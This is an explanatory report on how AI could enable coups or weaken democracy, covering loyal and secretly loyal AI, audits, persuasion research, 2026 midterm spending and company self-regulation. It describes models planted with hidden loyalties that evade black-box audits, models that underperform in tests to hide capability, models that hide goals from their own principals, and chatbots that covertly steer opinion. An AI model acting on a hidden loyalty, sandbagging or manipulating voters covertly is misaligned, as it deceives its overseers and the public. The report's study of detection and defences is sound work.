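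One risk is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning it openly obeys the head of an institution and nobody else. Forethought does not expect this by default, since many people will want AI in government to follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to prefer obedient systems. A company's managers may decide that extra ethical limits reduce productivity too much, and a head of state may argue that military machines should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this might be legal in the United States, although he considers it contrary to the constitution's intent.

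Writing better rules is hard, partly because an AI system might have to act while a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. Strict obedience to the law also would not fully replace human judgement, because people sometimes do right by breaking the law. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gives the example of American independence, which was illegal under British law.

Another risk factor is secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. That actor could be an executive, an official or a foreign state. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that adversaries have more reason to tamper with models as governments use them for intelligence analysis and military operations.

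Forethought considers company leaders the most likely culprits. So many people now work on a prominent model that it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in it without anyone noticing. If AI did the research, an executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Armed forces might eventually buy systems that someone had compromised years earlier.

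The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A company can pull ahead of its rivals, and access can also narrow inside the company. Executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of a model that most staff are not allowed to use. As AI replaced researchers, fewer people would know what the model could do. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately underperform in tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

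### Who might try, and by what route

| Who | Main advantage | Most plausible route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | First access to the strongest models | Secretly loyal military AI, or a privately built force | Audits, and the lack of any force of their own |
| Head of state | Legal authority over ministries and armed forces | Dismantling checks with openly loyal AI | Courts, legislators, officials and voters |
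| Military officials | Command of troops and weapons | Military coup with automated forces | Units outside their command |

In a military coup, the plotters would need to control enough automated weapons to deter everyone else. Forethought describes three ways to gain that control: a command structure that gives one person too much authority, a hidden loyalty, or hacking.

A coup could also use a privately built force, which would not require the army to automate anything. In Forethought's scenario, a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI builds a huge number of factories and robots, then uses them to make weapons when the government tries to break the company up. Raising a private army now takes so many people and so much time that the state would notice. Automation would reduce the number of people who could reveal the plan, but the factories would still be slow to build and hard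 to hide, which makes this the least plausible route in the near future.

Companies have rarely seized states, and Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried. His closest precedents involve rich American firms in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a coup to protect its interests. He thinks arms makers have not done so because their weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and because several suppliers would have to conspire. Neither obstacle would remain if weapons were autonomous and a single company dominated the supply of AI.

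An elected leader can take power more gradually, by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists and changing the law until no checks remain. Political scientists call this an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Leaders who attempt this today need plausible justifications to hold their coalition together, and officials may refuse their worst orders. If AI did the officials' work, the leader would need fewer allies and have less need to justify each step.

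### Would armed forces hand over enough?

According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. The human check remains as long as a person still has to carry out the order. But Forethought expects military competition to push armed forces towards full autonomy, and a war or the threat of one to cut testing short.

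A coup might not require a fully automated army. Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of the machines could be enough if they were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming military AI to stay out of politics would therefore help whoever moved first. But a partly automated army would still include armed people, who might resist once they realised that only machines were supporting the coup.

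Davidson himself raises a better objection to the company route. An army will use hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than a single model, to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company whose model helped design these systems would need its hidden control to survive in all of them. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already have reason to look for sabotage by foreign spies. Davidson thinks the task may be impossible. Forethought counters that if one company's AI designed most of the systems in a hurry, they might share the same weaknesses.

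This complexity would not stop a head of state, who could rely on the official chain of command. That route depends on a government putting too much automated force under one person's orders, and no technical obstacle prevents it from doing so.

### Would rivals with similar AI resist?

Filan asks why other people would not use their own powerful AI to stop a coup. Davidson says it depends on how the plotters seize power. If they have exclusive access to the most capable AI, nobody else has AI good enough to stop them. If they rely on openly loyal systems, rivals may have equally good AI but no way to use it, because they cannot install it on government-owned robots or give it an official's legal powers.

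For now, rivals are a strong obstacle to a company trying to seize power. The leading developers are roughly level, and a secret loyalty planted in one company's model would probably not exist in another's. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* therefore suggests having models from several companies check each other's work. The essay also says that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead eventually, which would leave no comparable models to check its own. That forecast assumes that AI progress will keep accelerating, which is far from certain.

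Rivals offer less protection against a president. Their AI could help judges, journalists and legislators understand what was happening and plan a response, but it could not make the government's machines disobey.

### Could a secret loyalty survive an audit?

One public model has already shown an undisclosed bias towards a particular person, though this is not evidence of a plot. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model identified xAI as its maker.

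Researchers have since planted loyalties in models on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. The models encouraged such acts in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition. They did so in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not meet it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

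Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty from outside by questioning the models and prompting them in unusual ways. These methods found nothing when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or knew the triggering condition but not the politician. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, no method succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time on the three models. With full information, an automated auditor could often trigger the behaviour, but one model without a planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers even more often.

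Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how worrying each one was. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven given the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three given the highest rating was planted. These numbers are tiny, but finding a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might use training data that looks harmless.

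The loyalty in this experiment was also much simpler than one that could support a coup. It made a chatbot give harmful encouragement in one kind of conversation. A coup would need a system that looked for opportunities to help its beneficiary and chose its own methods. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build such a system with current techniques.

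Auditors did somewhat better in other tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts by chatting with the model and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22 per cent. These rates cover all 14 behaviours, some as obvious as constant flattery, so they are not detection rates for secret loyalty. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

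A newer method does not require the auditor to guess the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns it more readily than one that does not. The method distinguished five specially built models from their harmless counterparts after ten prompting methods had failed. It also worked on seven AuditBench models, but these did not include the one with the secret loyalty. The auditor still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

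Auditors can at least narrow down whom a model might serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and company heads, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 including technical insiders. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each candidate with each plausible trigger, at around 20 automated conversations per pair. With 25 people and 100 triggers, that is 50,000 conversations. Running these would be a small job for a frontier AI company, though Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive. Auditors would find it harder to think of the right trigger.

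An insider would also have to give the order. If AI did the work of planting a loyalty, someone would probably have to ask for it in plain language, which would leave a record. The loyalty would then have to survive any later training.

A secret loyalty could probably survive an audit by outsiders who can only talk to the model. It would be much harder to hide from auditors who could also read the training data and the staff's instructions to AI systems. The executives whom Forethought worries about most are also the people best placed to withhold or alter those records, so whether a loyalty would stay hidden depends heavily on whether anyone else controls the records.

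### Would the AI obey the person who ordered the coup?

Filan suggests that someone plotting a coup should fear their own AI. A model that can hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from the person it seems to serve. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-20 chance of handing the country to the AI.

Davidson replies that a model can be able to deceive without being inclined to. A company could train a model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself, and these might give the company good reason to trust the model. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before models can scheme successfully, because a large AI workforce could work on planting the loyalty, whereas a scheming model would have to work everything out by itself.

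He accepts part of Filan's point. A plotter would need to get the model into the armed forces faster than a cautious company would, so fear of losing control could deter some people. But he doubts this offers much protection, because companies may deploy their models widely anyway.

An AI system that disobeys a coup plotter might still not protect everyone else. Forethought points out that a coup could succeed with an AI system that only seemed loyal and later pushed the plotter aside. Citizens would lose their government either way. Only an obviously unreliable AI system would be likely to deter a plotter.

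An AI system could refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might. But this would replace the human check only if the plotter could not retrain the model or get hold of a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He considers it likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will use it to gain somewhat more influence. He is less sure that anyone would take an outrageous step such as planting a secret loyalty in the AI, or that it would work, and he gave each of these about 40 per cent. Those two figures multiply to 16 per cent, not 10, and he then remarked that the total should perhaps be higher because a president could also attempt a coup.

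The routes also differ too much for one number to be very informative. A company's leaders would need a large technical lead, AI systems whose secret loyalty to them went undetected, and control over a complicated military. A head of state would need to install obedient systems in enough of the right places without meeting enough resistance to stop them, but would not need secrecy or better AI than anyone else. Davidson thinks the risk is highest in countries such as China and Russia, where rulers have already removed most of the checks on their power.

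## How democratic institutions could weaken without a coup

Democratic disruption can begin without a seizure of power. Citizens can lose the ability to choose and constrain those who govern them even while elections take place on schedule and ministers obey the courts. But people can easily stretch the term to cover any political outcome they dislike, so it helps to test it on hard cases.

Suppose a government lawfully allows data centres that most residents oppose. This is not disruption, because residents can still sue, protest and vote the government out. In a similar case in the United States, Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races in the elections that gave Democrats control of Congress. Allowing the data centres would become disruptive if the government also postponed the election or stopped courts from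 hearing complaints, because citizens could then no longer reverse the decision.

A government that cannot act without one supplier's AI is a less clear case. The election may be fair, but the winner can do only what the supplier is willing to support. However, many states buy fighter jets from a single manufacturer without being governed by it. The supplier's power over the government depends on how quickly the government could replace it or compel it to keep working.

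An election swung by mass persuasion is even harder to classify as democratic disruption, because campaigns are meant to persuade people. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A party that wins with better arguments has not disrupted democracy, even if a machine wrote them. Mass persuasion more plausibly counts as disruption if voters cannot tell who is trying to influence them, if the claims are false, or if only one side has the technology.

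### Governments that depend on a private supplier

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how governments could come to depend on AI without anyone planning it. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. AI systems would then carry out much of the resulting policy. Governments would have ordinary reasons to use them, since AI officials would be fast, cheap and consistent, and a state that refused might fall behind its rivals. Oversight boards might survive but find the systems too complicated to review without more AI.

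An AI supplier gains different kinds of power from running a government's operations and from advising it. If its systems pay pensions or process tax returns, it could threaten to withdraw those systems, but everyone would notice. If its systems brief ministers, it could influence decisions quietly by leaving out options it disliked. Briefings could also skew decisions by accident, since ministers who got all of them from one model would inherit that model's errors.

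The US government recently had the upper hand in a conflict with an AI company. According to The New Republic's opinion piece *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026), the Trump administration cut the entire federal government off from an AI company that had refused the Pentagon. The administration would hardly have done so if the government could not function without that company's models.

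The article focuses on the opposite risk, that the government will control what chatbots say. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. Secretly biased chatbots are a real danger, but the policy would let the administration decide what counts as ideological. That authority, combined with the government's power as a customer, could push companies to favour whoever is in office.

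For now, a government could switch to a rival company's model or run a slightly weaker open model on its own machines. Switching would take time, especially for an agency that had dismissed the people who used to do the work. If one company pulled far ahead in an intelligence explosion, the alternatives would also be much worse than the system they replaced.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

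Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It would largely disappear if AI replaced human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate control to weaken as well.

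The argument applies to taxes, security forces and the law. Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, which gives them a reason to invest in schools and skilled work. If AI produced most of the wealth, governments would have less reason to make those investments. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, but automated forces might not, and AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they grew. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complex for citizens to use against the state.

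Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people's votes and protests have less and less effect, but this would be hard to recognise because people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services. In the absolute form, people may be unable to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. Neither form requires an intelligence explosion, though a faster transition would leave less time to respond.

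*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Rentier states earn most of their income from natural resources rather than from their citizens' work, so they gain little by educating their citizens. Drago and Laine expect states that rely on taxes from AI companies to have as little reason to invest in their citizens. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich states. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

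However, rentier states differ enormously in how well they provide for their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's ruler spent heavily on public services though he did not answer to voters, so good services do not prove that citizens have power.

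Norway is a better counterexample, because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that strong institutions can survive even when the state has another source of money. Similarly, pensioners do little taxable work, but politicians court them because they vote.

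Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove more than the need for taxpayers. Norway's oil did not replace its soldiers, police and civil servants, but advanced AI and robots might. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop the rest of the economy. Norway therefore shows that democracy can survive when citizens lose one kind of leverage, but nobody has tested whether it could survive if they lost nearly all of it.

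*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People losing their incomes would have good reason to interrupt that progress while their votes still counted. The backlash against data centres in 2026 came long before AI had replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance by influencing policy and public opinion.

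The argument explains the incentives well but gives little indication of how strong they would be. It relies on an analogy with oil and on a degree of automation that no country has reached.

### How persuasive AI is

AI could also weaken citizens' control by changing what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far, comparing AI with expert human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

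The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of preparation on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI by 21.3 pence.

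AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to the length and speed of a human's, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinion moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims.

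When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's persuasive effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore need to reach voters shortly before an election, or repeatedly.

Experiments around real elections found smaller but substantial effects. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points towards the candidate the chatbot favoured. About one in 25 American participants and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed their stated vote. The participants knew they were talking to AI, and the experiments measured how people said they would vote, not how they voted. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade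 people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behaviour.

### Covert and open influence

People in such experiments are usually paid to listen, unlike real voters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

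Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, a roughly tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

The two treatments differed in more than secrecy. The covert chatbot could argue only when users brought up economic policy, while the open conversation raised it directly. The covert chatbot's weak result may therefore partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and the result might be different for a subject that came up every day.

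Covert influence also has an advantage in scale. A shift of one percentage point among a million users changes 10,000 minds. Open conversations that shift opinion by 21 points would have to reach about 48,000 willing listeners to change as many. Only a company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone who can secretly control it, could influence a million users without first winning their attention. A one-point shift could matter in a very close election if it carried over to votes, but Velez and colleagues measured opinion on a single policy.

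Open influence is much stronger per conversation, but opponents, journalists and the target can see it and respond. Campaigns also have to pay to reach people, not just to run the model. Simon cites an estimate that, with this included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would be a useful saving for a campaign but would not transform politics. If both sides had equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out.

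Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could still gain power in that case, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Wealthy campaigns could also buy better systems than their opponents have. But cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer organisations.

Voters who ask a chatbot for advice fall between the covert and open cases. The New Republic describes a Californian who uploaded a ballot with 61 candidates for governor to Claude and asked which ones fitted his values. The chatbot helped him narrow the choice to two. Another voter asked Claude whom to vote for. Users would pay full attention to a secretly biased answer, and it would still look like neutral help. Velez and colleagues did not test this situation, which may be the most worrying one for elections.

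Labels would help only if they gave people the right information. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as written by either AI or a human expert. The labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling users a chatbot was meant to persuade them did reduce its effect. In one version, users saw the exact instructions the chatbot had been given. This kind of disclosure depends on the operator's honesty, so it would not stop a company from hiding its aims.

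Covert influence could also come from many fake people instead of one trusted assistant. SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You'll Never See Coming* (2026) describes how swarms of AI personas could join online communities, build credibility and make it seem that everyone agrees. Such swarms have not yet appeared on a large scale. Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the researchers who raised the concern, expects people to trust unknown voices less as a result, which could make it harder for ordinary citizens to be heard.

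*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, November 2026) found no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in experiments had carried over to the real world. This is reassuring about open campaigns, which would be hard to miss, but less so about covert ones. On present evidence, AI persuasion looks more like a stronger form of campaigning than a way to control an electorate.

### Political money in the 2026 midterms

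Companies can also try to influence the people who write the rules. In the United States, they and their investors can give unlimited sums to super PACs, political committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Two networks with opposite views on AI regulation dominated the industry's spending in the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the following figures.

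| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

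OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also major donors to Leading the Future. The two networks disagreed partly about whether a single federal law should override state AI laws, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* explains.

The success rates in the table are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Both networks also concentrated on primaries, where parties choose their candidates, and put $50.7 million into them, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

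Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Because the side with less money won, the result does not show that money decided the race. The $8 million may still have affected the result, since nobody knows how Bores would have done without it.

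In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. These losses could reflect the AI industry's unpopularity, a national swing to the Democrats, or both. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes both trends, but the results alone don't show how much each contributed.

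White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. Their side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided, after spending about $75 million on the losing campaigns and $28 million on the winning ones. The crypto committee Fairshake alone spent $166 million during the election, so these losses may reflect crypto spending more than AI spending.

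The midterms therefore provide no good evidence that AI money can buy elections, and some evidence that voters can resist it. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But the industry could afford to spend far more. The two networks together spent only about 0.1 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue in August. Elon Musk of xAI spent more than $445 million, nearly four times the networks' total, although he has many political interests besides AI.

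Political money can also influence policy without changing any election result, because a legislator may quietly drop a bill for fear of becoming a target. Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's strategy of building a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies. Money spent in favour of regulation raises the same concern, since Public First's donors include a company that the new rules would govern. A network's effect on democracy is better judged by whether voters can see who is paying than by whether one likes its policies. HR News reports that both sides have problems with transparency. Leading the Future, for example, has a non-profit arm that can run political issue advertisements without naming its donors.

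### AI as an aid to democracy

The abilities that make AI a threat to democracy could also strengthen it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews early evidence on both sides. In one experiment, an AI system suggested more polite wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, which improved the conversation and made opponents more willing to respect each other's right to disagree. In another, AI read group members' private opinions and wrote statements they could jointly support. Participants preferred these to statements written by people, and the process brought their views closer together.

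AI can also correct false beliefs by supplying facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. A version that provided relevant facts and counterarguments, but wasn't told to persuade, still reduced belief by nearly 12 points. A version that had to persuade without evidence reduced it much less. This is encouraging as long as the facts are true, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims can be just as persuasive.

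*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 34-chapter handbook whose proposals include AI that explains official language, helps people turn everyday experience into political arguments, and finds contradictions in public debates. Many of the proposals are designs or small trials, and the handbook also warns of bias and false information. Summerfield and colleagues add that AI could tell citizens about their rights and help officials use data better.

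Voters are already saving time by using chatbots. One man in Baltimore told The New York Times that researching his ballot took one hour with Claude, down from about 20. But Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes chatbots that did not recognise a Denver-area transit board as an elected body. A candidate for the board solved the problem by creating profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia. In Scotland, a chatbot invented a candidate.

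AI might help most with oversight, where governments and companies now have far more staff than the people who check them. An opposition party, newspaper or audit office with a good model could read thousands of contracts and regulations that it could not examine before. It would lose much of this benefit if the government had a far better model, or if the company under investigation also supplied the investigators' AI.

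## Why companies might restrain themselves, and why they might not

If a company with a lead in AI research limited its own power, its lead would threaten democracy much less, and there would be less need for new law. Frontier AI companies are in some ways well placed to do this. They know more than anyone else about their own systems, and they pay experts salaries that governments struggle to match. They can also restrict an internal model overnight, while a law may take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

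Careless companies can also lose money and trust. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The need to win customers' trust helped make the whole aviation industry safer. Only 20 per cent of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Boeing worked closely with the federal regulator on safety, and major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five by 1991, even though airlines flew at least ten times as much.

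### The race to the top

Amodei gives his fullest recent defence of voluntary responsibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argues that one careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry through a "race to the top". The company does this by showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, not by building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt safety techniques the company publishes, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

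Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to direct them.

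This is plausible in an industry where companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei gives no figures for how many practices spread this way or how much they cost the companies that copied them. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore sees two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the most careful company is not careful enough. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz finds its record mixed. Both think voluntary action is not enough, and Amodei wants regulation in addition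 to legal liability.

### A game between two companies

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how strong the rewards for care would need to be. Two companies each choose to develop AI carefully or to race. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they take more risks and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful company gets 0. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other company faces the same choice.

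| Choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Be careful, with a reputational reward of 2 | 5 | 2 |

Without penalties or rewards, racing is always the better choice for each company. A company that races gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful.

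A penalty of 2 for racing makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, care now yields 3 and racing yields 2. Against a racing rival, care yields 0 and racing yields −1. A reputational reward of 2 for care has the same effect, with care yielding 5 to racing's 4 against a careful rival and 2 to racing's 1 against a racing one. Any penalty or reward above 1 would be enough, because racing never gains a company more than 1. Supporters and critics of voluntary responsibility can therefore agree that companies are tempted to race and still disagree about whether lawsuits, customers and job candidates provide large and reliable enough incentives to resist.

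Reliable detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If outsiders catch only one racing company in ten, a penalty of 2 lowers a racing company's payoff by just 0.2 on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 10 to deter racing. A larger prize also makes racing harder to deter. If an intelligence explosion raised a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 10, racing against a careful rival would still yield 8 after a penalty of 2, compared with 3 for being careful.

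Companies that compete repeatedly have another reason to be careful. Suppose each company stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. Racing first raises a company's payoff by 1 immediately but lowers it by 2 in each round that follows. With these payoffs, staying careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one third. But this works only if each company can see what the other did, and a company that expects an intelligence explosion to settle the contest for good may not expect another round.

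Anthropic has described similar incentives. In June 2026, it conceded that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to those that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) quotes the company's warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous".

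### Hidden systems and the company as its own guard

Being careful improves a company's reputation only if outsiders can see it, and they see little of how companies use their internal models. Stix and colleagues considered it plausible that companies used internal systems with minimal scrutiny, but found no public evidence either way.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how voluntary standards can act as a "smoke screen" when outsiders cannot measure performance. A careless company that signs the standard gets the same credit as a careful one without the expense, so companies have less reason to spend money on care. A promise about internal deployment is especially open to this problem because the public may never encounter the system it covers.

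The other difficulty is that a company's leaders could benefit if it became too powerful, which is the outcome they are supposed to prevent. By contrast, the owner of a chemical plant has selfish reasons to prevent an explosion, because it would harm the owner as well as the neighbours. The threat of liability would also stop deterring a company's leaders if they became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

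Leaders with good intentions can easily come to see their company's growing power as a safety measure if they believe the company is more responsible than its rivals. The leaders of each company could believe this, and outsiders would have no good way to tell who was right.

### Checks inside the company

One way to ease this problem is to give other people inside the company the power to refuse its leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Twitter. Elon Musk's offer for the company was so high that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. Public-benefit status is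 meant to give directors room to refuse such an offer.

But the companies have wide leeway to decide what benefits the public. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The status makes it easier for directors to put safety before profit, but does little to force them to.

Anthropic has added an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees vote as a unit through a special share that pays them nothing, so they have no financial stake in the company's success. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can elect and remove a majority of the board.

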